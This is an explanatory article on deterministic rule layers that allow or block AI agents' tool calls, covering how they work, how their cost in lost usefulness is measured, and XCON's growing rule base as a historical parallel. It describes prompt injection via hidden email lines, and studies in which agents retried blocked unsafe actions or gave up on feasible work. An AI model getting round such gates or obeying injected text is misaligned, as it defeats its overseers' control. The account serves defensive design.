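# The usefulness cost of rigid rule layers placed around learned agents

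## What is a rule layer, and why put one around a learned agent?

A rule layer is a set of fixed checks between an AI agent and the tools it uses. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and the checks allow or refuse it before anything happens. Engineers also call such a layer a gate, and the software that evaluates its rules a policy engine.

A learned agent's behaviour comes from training rather than from a procedure a programmer wrote. Most of the agents discussed here are language models that act by calling software tools. Training lets the same model book a flight or answer a complaint without anyone scripting either task, but it also makes the model hard to predict. A model that reads email and web pages is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material to redirect the agent. A rule layer counters this unpredictability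 with deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same inputs and involves no sampling or model judgement.

The idea is older than language models. In the 1970s, computer-security engineers were already asking that a system check every access to every object. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the launch post for an open-source gate, compares its policy engine to an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do to the machine. But a kernel mostly handles requests that are easy to allow or refuse, such as opening a file. An agent's requests include paying a stranger or forwarding a document. A fixed rule will get some of those wrong, and useful work will be lost as a result.

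### One action from start to finish

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of the policies that a gate can guarantee, uses an example small enough to follow all the way through. An assistant works for one user. It has a tool that sends email and a tool that transfers money, and it operates under these rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
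- Its transfers to any one payee never exceed a fixed cap in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant paid an electrician $350 this morning. In the afternoon, the user asks it to pay a second invoice, for $200. The model cannot move money itself, so it produces a tool call containing the tool's name and its arguments, here the payee and the amount. The gate intercepts this call. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a gate that enforces written policies such as an airline's booking terms. They define its decision as a function of the tool, the arguments and a store of recorded facts. The function returns either "allow" or "block", and a block includes the rule responsible.

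For the electrician's invoice, the email rule has nothing to test. The record shows no revocation. That leaves the cap, for which the gate needs a running total, and Ray models this as one counter for each combination of payee and day. If *s* is the amount already spent, *v* the proposed transfer and *c* the cap, the transfer may run only when

*s* + *v* ≤ *c*.

Here $350 + $200 = $550, so the gate blocks the payment call. A $120 invoice would have gone through and raised the counter to $470. The date comes from a trusted clock because an agent that could set the date could start a new day whenever it ran out of allowance.

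The cap is a stateful rule, meaning its result depends on what has already happened. Some part of the system has to store that history, and often it isn't the policy engine. In the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft later added to its toolkit, the host program passes in earlier tool calls and approvals with every request.

A refusal need not end the task. In the gate that Yu and colleagues built, a blocked call returns an error to the agent that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence behind it, so the agent can plan again. The assistant might pay the electrician $150 now and $50 tomorrow, or tell the user about the cap. *Sapien* (2026) describes a gate that uses a policy generated anew for each task. This gate also returns refusals to the agent, on the ground that passing them to the user shifts the burden of enforcement onto a person. How much this helps depends on whether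 the rules leave the agent another legitimate way to proceed.

### Prohibitions and preconditions

Each rule tests one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the recipient is on the approved list". A prohibition blocks a call while its predicate holds. A precondition blocks a call until its predicate holds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a prohibition in a single line of logic:

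`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

Under this rule, the gate denies action *a* if all three conditions hold: the action sends something outside, untrusted material influenced it, and it carries a secret. The assistant's email rule has the same structure, with one predicate for the recipient and another for personal data in the body. Whether the body contains personal data is a question of meaning, which Ray leaves to a fallible judge.

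An author can often write the same policy as a prohibition or a precondition. "Block sending if the user has revoked access" and "block sending unless the user's grant of access is in force" have the same effect when the facts are complete, but different effects when a fact is missing. Suppose the service that holds the access record is down, so the gate has no entry. Under the prohibition, the gate finds no revocation and allows the email. Under the precondition, it finds no grant and blocks the email. Yu and colleagues therefore had their compiler, the program that turns policy text into rules, favour preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. They also made each confirmation valid for only one attempt, so retrying a failed transfer needs fresh approval. These cautious choices make the assistant less useful. During the outage, an assistant with the precondition can't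 send even harmless emails.

A rule's effect can be hard to predict without knowing how the engine handles missing data and failed lookups. Under Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, a condition that refers to an absent field counts as false, so a deny rule that tests the field does not match and the engine moves on to the next rule. If the lookup crashes instead, the engine denies the action outright. The same email could therefore be allowed if a record is absent but blocked if the lookup crashes.

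Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), the design record for the second behaviour, accepts that a misconfigured rule will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. It argues that people notice blocked actions quickly, whereas an engine that allowed actions on error could fail without anyone noticing, and an attacker could trigger the errors on purpose.

### When no rule matches

Now suppose a developer gives the assistant another tool that books meetings, and no existing rule mentions it. Under default-allow, a call that matches no rule runs, while under default-deny, the gate refuses it until somebody writes a rule that permits it.

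Both settings are in use. Microsoft's draft specification allows unmatched actions unless the policy's author changes the default. The gateway from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, initially blocks everything, and policies then allow specific calls, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. In Cedar, the gateway's rule language, a call needs at least one matching "permit" rule, and AWS states that any matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit. Suppose a shop's rules permit refunds under $500 and forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The forbid rule blocks a $100 refund on a four-month-old order, and a $600 refund on yesterday's order fails because no permit rule covers it.

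Rule order matters in Microsoft's engine but not in Cedar, because Microsoft's engine sorts rules by priority and applies the first match. If an owner ranks "allow transfers to the landlord" above the revocation rule, the rent still goes out after revocation. The specification includes a setting in which any denial overrides permission, but that is not the default.

Security engineers have long favoured default-deny because its mistakes are easier to notice. If an action is missing from a list of permissions, the system refuses it and someone complains, whereas an action missing from a list of prohibitions goes through, perhaps for months, without anyone noticing. But default-deny also blocks legitimate actions that nobody foresaw. Such a refusal is a false block, meaning that the people who wrote the policy would have permitted the action. The meeting tool is useless from its first day until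 someone with authority over the rules allows it.

### Why the checks sit outside the model

A rule layer is less simple than writing the rules into the model's instructions, but the evidence suggests that models don't follow such instructions reliably. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found that they could not reliably keep to their tool permissions even when given an explicit list of authorised tools. Yu and colleagues ran an undefended agent, a fairly small open model with 26 billion parameters, on simulated airline customer service with the policy in its prompt. Of the calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about user confirmation. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, at 86.9%. Neither is a frontier model, and stronger models may well break the policy less often, but that would still not guarantee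 compliance. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this style of control "Pretty Please" enforcement. It accepts prompts as guidance, but recommends hard mechanisms wherever a policy is concrete enough to support them.

AWS concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. Because the model's plan is in doubt, the model cannot also enforce the limits on that plan.

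In Yu and colleagues' design, facts enter the store only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. Suppose the assistant reads an email with a hidden line saying that the user has already approved a payment to a new account. The model may treat this as true and repeat it, but repeating it does not record the approval as a fact in the store.

The gate cannot be as independent of the arguments, because the model writes them. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model, and the rule can only restrict it to permitted values. Similarly, the daily cap allows a $100 transfer whether it goes to the right electrician or the wrong one.

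### The case for determinism

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record of 26 March, rules out using a second language model as the gate, because no language model may take part in the decision to allow or deny. It argues that controls that must be testable, auditable and safe under failure cannot depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the index of the toolkit's design choices, lists the decision as accepted.

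The main argument for a rule layer is that its decisions are repeatable. If the gate refuses the $200 transfer today, it will refuse it again whenever the facts are the same. A developer can therefore write a test for the case, and an auditor who has the log can replay the decision and find the rule behind it. Developers can also check simple rules before deployment. AWS has software that examines a whole Cedar rule set and flags, for instance, a permit that can never apply because it requires a customer to be gold and platinum at once.

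Speed is another reason to use a rule layer, because the check runs before every action. Microsoft reports that its engine adds less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while its design record lists delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for guards based on language models. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival design in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before each state-changing call, and simulations with that design took 74% longer on average.

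Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, emphasize limiting worst-case harm. Their sample policy blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The $500 limit holds no matter what an attacker has persuaded the model to try.

Several of these advocates sell or distribute gates, but repeatability follows from the design, not from their word. Its value is limited, however. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule-based system for controlling agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A rule with a mistake in it makes the same mistake every time. Microsoft also concedes that nuanced reasoning about open text has to happen outside the final decision, for example when people draft the policies.

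### What a fixed rule gives up

A rule checks something simple as a proxy for something harder to judge. The assistant's owner wants to prevent theft and expensive mistakes, and has no objection to an electrician receiving $550 in one day. A spending cap limits theft and mistakes, but it also blocks the $1,400 rent that the user owes and asked the assistant to pay. The approved list stops a passport scan from reaching a fraudster, but also from reaching the hotel that needs it for check-in. Díaz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email sent just after the agent has read a document may be the summary the user wanted or a theft of the contents. It is hard to distinguish the two with a simple static rule. They warn that restrictions built from classical software can "overly restrict utility".

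The gate is over-blocking when false blocks are frequent enough to reduce the useful work done. The same rule can be a nuisance for one user and ruinous for another, depending on the requests that reach it. For example, a $500 payment cap blocks a household's rent once a month but a building firm's payments all day.

A rule is brittle if it fails abruptly on a case its author did not foresee. For example, if the user's accountant moves to a new email domain, a rule that allowed tax documents through on Monday blocks them all on Tuesday, even though the accountant is the same person and the documents are the same.

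The natural fix is to add exceptions, which leads to rule proliferation. The owner adds one exception for the landlord and another for hotels, then narrows the hotel exception after a fake booking site exploits it. Each change is sensible when the owner makes it, but after enough of them, nobody can say with confidence what the rules permit or what the next change will break.

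## How is lost usefulness measured?

An owner deciding whether to add an exception for the landlord needs to know how much work the current rule prevents. Some measures count refused calls, while others count unfinished tasks. The results often differ, so a rule can seem to prevent almost no work by one measure and a lot by the other.

### The basic measures

The false-block rate is the share of permitted calls that the gate refuses. The miss rate is the share of forbidden calls that it lets through. Suppose the assistant proposes 950 permitted calls and 50 forbidden ones, and the gate refuses 19 of the permitted calls and lets through 2 of the forbidden ones. Its false-block rate is 19/950, or 2%, and its miss rate is 2/50, or 4%. Neither rate means much alone, because a gate that refuses every call has a miss rate of zero.

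Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes when no attack is present. Agents fail many of these tasks even without a gate, so the usefulness lost to a gate is benign utility without it minus benign utility with it. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated retail conversations, gives an agent credit for safe refusals only in proportion to its success on matching legitimate requests, so an agent that refuses everything gets no credit.

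Transparency is stricter than any of these rates. Ray calls a gate transparent if it never alters a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. Ray also defines a rate called utility loss, the probability that the gate alters an action given that the action was compliant.

Both of Ray's definitions take the policy as given. A gate can be perfectly transparent and still stop the $1,400 rent payment, because the payment exceeds the cap as written, but the owner counts that as a false block. Testers will miss this lost usefulness if they label calls by the text of the rule instead of asking the owner.

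### A refused call is not a failed task

If the gate wrongly blocks a payment to the electrician, the assistant can still complete the task when it's able to split the payment over two days. If the gate instead wrongly blocks the lookup that finds the invoice, the assistant can't pay anything, and the whole task fails.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured lost usefulness for both calls and tasks. The researchers put a deterministic gate around five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and each model attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks. Without the gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. They completed 68.9% when the gate reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 70.9% and the ungated rate could be due to chance.

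The number of blocked calls changed much more, falling from 983 with the bare refusal to 719 with the explanation. The rules were the same in both conditions, but agents that didn't know why a call had failed often sent it again. One model's 271 blocked calls were attempts at 141 distinct actions. Most of the blocks were correct. Of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped across both conditions, Sankar and colleagues identify 164 that were stopped only by two rules stricter than the written policy.

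Task totals can also hide refusals. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports configurations that had identical task totals but refused different actions. One refused two harmless web requests. Another refused five harmless web requests and five shell commands, at least four of which only encoded a public file. The paper also reports how often agents recovered after a refusal, ranging from 2 of 2 runs to 4 of 8. These rates are hard to compare because each configuration had refusals in different runs.

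A pass-or-fail score also doesn't count the work an agent drops during a run. Three reviewers for *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that learns guardrails for coding agents, went through 300 guarded runs and judged that 55 had lost benign work, mainly because agents gave up on feasible work after a guardrail fired.

Measured usefulness also depends on the test's settings. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, lets a blocked agent revise its action but counts the run as a failure once the agent has used up a fixed number of attempts. A higher limit could turn some of those failures into successes, even with the same guard.

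### How small rates add up

Let *f* be the false-block rate per call and *n* the number of permitted calls in a task. If each call has the same independent chance of a false block, all *n* get through with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At *f* = 1%, which seems negligible for a single call, this comes to 9.6% for a task of 10 calls, 39.5% for 50 calls and 86.6% for 200.

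A fixed rule's false blocks are unlikely to be independent, however. A rule that wrongly refuses the accountant's new address will refuse it on every attempt, but it won't affect users who have no accountant. *Permission Denied* (2026) shows how unevenly denials were spread among coding agents working under strict operating-system restrictions. About a third of the runs (675 of 2,051) hit at least one restriction. Runs that hit the block on outside network access averaged 10.5 denials, and five of the 88 tasks produced half of all denials. Many of those denials may have been correct, but false blocks from a fixed rule should cluster for the same reason.

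Clustering doesn't change the average number of false blocks per task, which is *nf* for *n* calls at a false-block rate of *f*. With 50 calls and a 1% rate, the average is half a false block per task, but if the blocks fall ten to a task, only 5% of tasks contain any. In general, the share of affected tasks can range from *f*, if every call in those tasks is blocked, to *nf* (capped at 100%), if the blocks are spread as evenly as possible. In this example, the range is 1% to 50%. Narrowing it requires data on which tasks the blocks fell in, as well as the per-call rate.

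Recovery from false blocks matters just as much. Suppose the agent finds another legitimate route after a share *r* of false blocks. If calls are again independent, the chance that the agent fails to recover from at least one false block is 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. The last column below uses *r* = 0.8.

| Permitted calls in the task | At least one false block, independent calls | At least one false block, clumps of ten | At least one unrecovered false block, independent calls |
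|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 20% | 33.0% |

The four-in-five figure is only an illustration. In Sankar and colleagues' runs, agents later carried out 5.5% of the refused actions after a bare refusal and 9.1% after an explained one. But many of those refusals were correct, so these figures don't give the recovery rate for false blocks. Recovery is also less likely when false blocks cluster in one task, because an agent that has had ten calls blocked by the same rule probably has no other way to finish.

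### Replaying old runs and rerunning the agent

The easiest way to test a new gate is to apply its rules to recorded tool calls, such as last month's, and count the refusals. This works well for a question about a single call, such as whether the gate would have stopped a $200 payment. It also works if a refusal ends the run, because no later calls follow.

Most gates let the agent continue after a refusal, so a recording made without the gate can't be used to tell what would have happened after the first refusal. Suppose an assistant made a payment and then emailed a receipt. If a gate had refused the payment, the assistant might have split it, asked the user or given up, and the recording would include none of these.

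Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested how well logs recorded without a gate can predict what an agent would do with one. They recorded 7,200 runs of an agent working in a command-line sandbox, then estimated the effect of two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. Their main measure was harm, the share of runs in which the agent broke the sandbox's policy. For the stricter gate, they could only narrow harm to between 10.0% and 45.1% from the log alone. Restarting just the blocked runs from saved states gave an estimate of 15.8%, and a live test gave 16.5%. The restarts took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to settle the question. Replaying the log leaves the same uncertainty about task success, because the log doesn't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

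Replay also assumes that the agent behaves as before until the gate first acts. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate, it abandoned tasks more often than expected from the recordings.

The wording of a refusal can also change an agent's behaviour, so two gates with identical rules could produce very different runs. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 1,839 cases in which a gate had rightly blocked an action and any retry would have been unsafe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record's version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy, but 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

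Another option is to randomise interventions during live runs. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a design in which a fair coin flip at each eligible step determines whether to intervene, for instance by sending a tool call for review instead of executing it directly. The agent then continues from the result. Comparing outcomes with and without the intervention shows what it changed, without guessing how an old run would have continued.

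### Two agents with the same record

Ray proves that more data alone cannot fix the problem with replay. For example, two assistants, A and B, might each propose two actions. The first action is forbidden with probability *q*, and the gate has no way to determine whether it is forbidden in a particular case. If the first action runs, the second is always permitted. Without a gate, the two assistants therefore leave identical records, however many runs the developer collects.

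Assistants A and B differ only after a refusal. A's next action is permitted, whereas B's is forbidden with probability *p*. If the owner accepts no violations, the gate must refuse each assistant's first action, which is forbidden with probability *q*. The gate can then allow A's second action, so the expected number of false blocks for A is 1 − *q*. It must also refuse B's second action, which raises the expected number to (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*). With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, the gate makes an average of 0.9 false blocks per run for A and 1.6 for B.

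This difference can't be calculated from the ungated records, because they are identical for both assistants. The example is extreme in that the gate can't tell good actions from bad. A gate with exact predicates would never falsely block either assistant. But A could still finish its task after a correct refusal while B kept proposing forbidden actions until it ran out of time, and the ungated records wouldn't show that either.

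### What live reruns found

Ray also reran an agent live on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, team chat, travel and office tasks, for 949 episodes in each condition. The agent was a small model with 7 billion parameters. Each gate used a model judge rather than fixed rules to score the risk of a proposed call, and blocked any call that scored above a threshold. The agent completed 25.4% of tasks without a gate, 24.3% with a lighter gate that blocked 12% of calls, and 18.0% with a heavier one that blocked 78%.

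| Tasks | Episodes per condition | Success, no gate | Success, lighter gate (calls blocked) | Success, heavier gate (calls blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | .382 | .396 (32%) | .375 (91%) |
| Team chat | 105 | .219 | .124 (35%) | .162 (60%) |
| Travel | 140 | .107 | .093 (0%) | .064 (62%) |
| Office | 560 | .264 | .264 (3%) | .163 (85%) |
| All | 949 | .254 | .243 (12%) | .180 (78%) |

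The share of calls blocked is a poor measure of how many tasks are lost. In banking, the heavier gate blocked 91% of calls but the success rate barely changed, while in the office tasks it blocked 85% and the success rate fell by nearly 40%. Ray doesn't explain the difference. Repeated attempts at the same blocked call may have inflated the banking figure, as they did for Sankar and colleagues.

In the travel row, success fell from .107 to .093, or about two episodes, even though the lighter gate blocked nothing. Changes of a point or two in a group this small can be noise, so they mean little. The overall fall to .180 is much more reliable, since the 95% intervals for the two conditions don't overlap.

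These reruns show that heavy blocking can greatly reduce how much work gets done, but they don't measure how much usefulness is lost to fixed rules, because a small and unreliable judge made the decisions. Every episode contained injected instructions, so the .254 is not strictly benign utility. AgentDojo labels whole episodes, not individual calls, so Ray declined to classify the blocked calls as right or wrong, and the 78% is therefore not a false-block rate.

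### Tests that cannot show the cost

A test can detect false blocks only if it includes legitimate actions that the rule layer might block. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated trials of a rule layer around a robot arm on a mobile base. The layer blocked 490 of the 507 unauthorised actions and none of the 493 authorised ones.

The gate's score of zero false rejections is weak evidence for its design, because all five comparison systems also scored zero, including one with no gate. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to the simulation's clear boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. The unauthorised trials involved a missing permission, a forbidden zone or a restricted object, which are the kinds of facts the gate reads. The researchers expect false rejections in real deployments, where the boundary is less clear.

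Even taken at face value, no refusals in 493 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if false blocks occur independently across calls, 26% of 50-call tasks would have at least one false block.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested model-based guardrails on safe instructions and found false-positive rates from about 3% to 27%. The agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.20% with the guardrail that had the lowest false-positive rate, and 45.15% with the one that had the highest.

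The permissions that a tester grants can change the result even more. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues let their agents read records but not change them. Completion of benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where those tasks rarely required changes, completion hardly moved from 75%, so a test of telecom alone would have found almost no loss of usefulness from the gate.

Zheng and colleagues designed their test so that safe and unsafe cases are similar. Their agents carry out 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on records that can change between the moment the agent reads them and the moment it acts. Suppose an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before it acts, someone either adds an audit note or marks the validation as failed. Both edits advance the record's version number, but only the second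 makes promotion unsafe.

One experiment compared three gates on a live database. The first blocks an action if anything in the system's state has changed, the second if the record's version has changed, and the third only if a condition for the action no longer holds. Each gate was tested on 1,600 harmless changes. The first blocked the action in every case, the second in 80% of cases, and the third in none. All three prevented every unsafe write on the hazards that the test's rules covered.

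The third gate's perfect score depends on having the right conditions. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, it let all five through. The two cruder gates caught three of them. Protecting against hazards that nobody wrote down means accepting some false blocks.

The measured loss depends on the denominator. In the same experiment, the first two gates' blocks of harmless changes come to 45.5% and 36.4% as a share of all 3,520 decisions, rather than of the 1,600 harmless changes. The measured loss also depends on the mix of cases. In a separate test with 16 programs editing records at once, the version check's blocks of harmless edits rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the harmless share of edits rose from 10% to 70%. The rule did not change, so a figure from one workplace may not apply to another with a different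 share of harmless activity.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026), which tests multi-agent systems, also controls its mix of cases. Half of the 240 cases in each condition are authorised under the current policy. Here too, a version check blocked wrong actions but could also withhold authorised ones.

### What a report on a gate should state

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting. It includes the policy language, the facts that the gate trusts, the miss and false-block rates at the setting in use, and whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it. Where blocking changes what the agent does next, Ray also asks for task success from paired live runs. The other experiments suggest some additions:

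- Who decided which refusals were wrong, and whether they worked from the text of the rule or from what its owner wanted.
- The number of permitted calls behind each false-block rate, and how many of them came close to the boundary.
- How the false blocks were spread across tasks and rules, along with the number of calls in a typical task.
- What the agent was allowed to do, what it learned from a refusal and how many attempts it had.
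- How much task success varies between repeated runs with no change to the gate.

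## What happened to the large rule bases of expert systems?

A test measures a gate's rules on a single day, but owners keep changing them for years. The longest record of the burden those changes create comes from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge through written rules. One of the best documented is R1, later renamed XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation.

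Digital let customers pick their own options, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11, the model XCON started with, had about 90 components. Some customers ordered parts that would not work together or left out parts they needed, so technical editors checked each order and worked out where everything went. Polit, a Digital employee, describes this step as a bottleneck in *R1 And Beyond*. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three attempts to automate it failed before Digital turned to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978.

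The people who maintained XCON had to keep a large set of written rules correct as the business changed. The owner of a gate has the same job, although XCON built configurations and a gate refuses actions.

### How one rule leads to another

XCON's knowledge took the form of production rules. Each has a list of conditions and the actions to carry out when all of them hold. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, a history of the project by its main developer, gives an example about placing circuit boards. Shortened, it reads:

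- **If** the program is placing boards in a box, the next board is a multiplexer for terminals, that board has no panel space yet, and a suitable backplane (the row of slots that boards plug into) has enough free slots,
- **then** start verifying panel space for a multiplexer.

The program keeps a description of the order and the partly built machine in its working memory. On each cycle, an interpreter selects a rule whose conditions match this memory and carries out the rule's actions, which change the memory. After the multiplexer rule runs, the memory records that the current job is verifying panel space, so the rules for that job now match. One of them runs, and the cycle repeats until no rule matches. This is called forward chaining, because the program works forward from the facts it has. McDermott put a typical order at about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at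 each.

If several rules match at once, the interpreter has to choose one. XCON relied heavily on a preference for special cases. When one rule matches on everything another does and more, the more specific rule runs. *Conflict Resolution*, a University of Texas at Austin description of XCON's rule language, OPS5, adds that the interpreter favours rules that involve the newest data.

Preferring special cases lets a programmer add an exception without editing the general rule. It also makes the general rule harder to understand, because an exception elsewhere in the rule base may run in its place.

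### From 250 rules to 10,000

The first prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. It configured simple orders correctly, and from its mistakes on harder ones McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. When experts reviewing its output explained a mistake, they usually brought up related situations that needed their own rules. Handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

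XCON's rule base kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives 6,200 rules after seven years. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland lecture notes on operating systems, gives 10,129 by September 1988 and cites Digital's own retrospective, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989).

| Date | Rules | Source |
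|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

The jump between 1986 and 1987 is probably exaggerated, because the later dates are mostly publication dates and different people may have counted different things, but the overall trend is clear enough.

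Soloway and colleagues also report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which is about 3,100 a year, or 60 a week. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, give similar figures of up to 6,000 rules, with 40–50% of the product knowledge changing each year. This is weak confirmation, because they took the rate of change from a 1988 publication by Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper with Soloway. Better support comes from their employer, AT&T, where some telephone products were changing nearly as fast.

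XCON took years to become highly accurate. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in finer details than the human editors worked out. Digital expected the program to soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40%.

Those reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16% of orders. McDermott concluded that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders by the end of the 50-order test. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives an accuracy of 95–98% and a total of 80,000 orders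 by the same year.

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and the Middlesex University page both put the savings at $25 million a year, while the University of Auckland notes put them at about $40 million, from avoiding the costs of mistakes. Even the lower figure is large compared with the cost of development. Bobrow and colleagues report that development had taken over 50 person-years by 1986. At a generous $200,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would have cost $10 million in total.

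### New products and new exceptions

A rule base can grow because the world changes or because its authors discover exceptions to existing rules. XCON's grew for both reasons, gaining about 350 rules between June and December 1980. Around 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room.

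Bobrow and colleagues cover a longer period. They break down the 2,500 or so rules added to the original system of about 750, a count that overlaps with the additions of 1980:

- Just under 40% made major refinements to the program's knowledge.
- About 10% made minor refinements to improve its output.
- About 35% dealt with new types of computer.
- About 15% extended the task, for example to the layout of cables.

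So about half the growth came from refining what the program already did. That half is the closest thing to a count of exceptions in these figures, though product changes could also have prompted some of the refinements.

The two kinds of growth call for different remedies. When Digital stopped selling a model, it could in principle delete that model's rules, so a company with a steady number of products might expect a steady number of rules, but the number of exceptions has no such limit. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999), a review of methods for keeping rule bases up to date, cites an expert system built by Paul Compton and colleagues that always needed one more essential change. Menzies concludes that a written record of expertise may never reach a final form, even when the subject itself is stable.

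The payment assistant's owner can likewise replace one electrician with another on the approved list, but each exception for a landlord or a hotel makes the rules longer.

### Why one more rule was expensive

The University of Auckland notes reproduce a complete XCON rule, with 14 conditions and five actions, for putting a disk drive in a cabinet. Several of the conditions describe the drive, its controller and the cabinet. Others only delay the rule until different rules have finished. For instance, the rule can't run while any cabinet of a certain type has an unused space for a disk drive, or while any drive on a particular connection, the "idc bus", has not yet been placed.

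These conditions create dependencies that are hard to see. Suppose a programmer changes another rule so that it sometimes leaves a drive on the idc bus unplaced. The cabinet rule then stops running for those orders, although nobody has edited it and neither rule refers to the other.

The cabinet rule also excludes five computer models by name. If Digital launched a sixth model that needed excluding, the rule would apply to it until someone extended the list. A gate that allows unmatched actions has the same weakness when a developer adds a new tool.

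The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. With 250 rules that is 31,125 pairs, and with 6,200 rules it is about 19.2 million. The rule base became 25 times larger, while the number of pairs grew more than 600-fold.

Most of those pairs never interact, because XCON's rules belonged to separate subtasks. If Digital could have split 6,200 rules into 100 fully independent groups of 62, only 189,100 pairs could have interacted, about 1% of the total. Wright and colleagues report that Digital did divide the rules into modules, partly because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. Such groups are rarely independent in practice because of conditions like those in the cabinet rule.

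After a change, programmers can look for unwanted effects with regression tests, which rerun old cases and compare the new results with the old ones. A computer can do the comparison, but a person has to decide whether a difference is an error or an improvement. With XCON, this took expertise. In the 1979 test, the experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48, or 58 hours in all.

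Another remedy is to rewrite the rules. In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months rebuilding XCON and reduced it from 750 rules to 500, even though the new version could do more. Some of the reduction came from a better rule language and from dropping tests that proved unnecessary. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, simplifying the program's strategies and replacing groups of specific rules with general ones. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a rule base convoluted, and he expected XCON to need rewriting again.

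Yet he also reported that the additions of 1980 had required almost no change to the existing rules, and took this as support for the view that rule-based programs are easy to extend. At 850 rules, new ones were easy to add, though the whole was already getting harder to understand. By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and was writing XCON's successor in it. A better language can make each rule easier to find and edit, but it doesn't reduce how much the rules must describe about Digital's products.

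Maintenance also took a lot of people, and Polit thought it was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital planned a group of 12 for the first year. Five of them were to work on the program itself, and those five needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Digital eventually trained its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

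### Cases outside the rules

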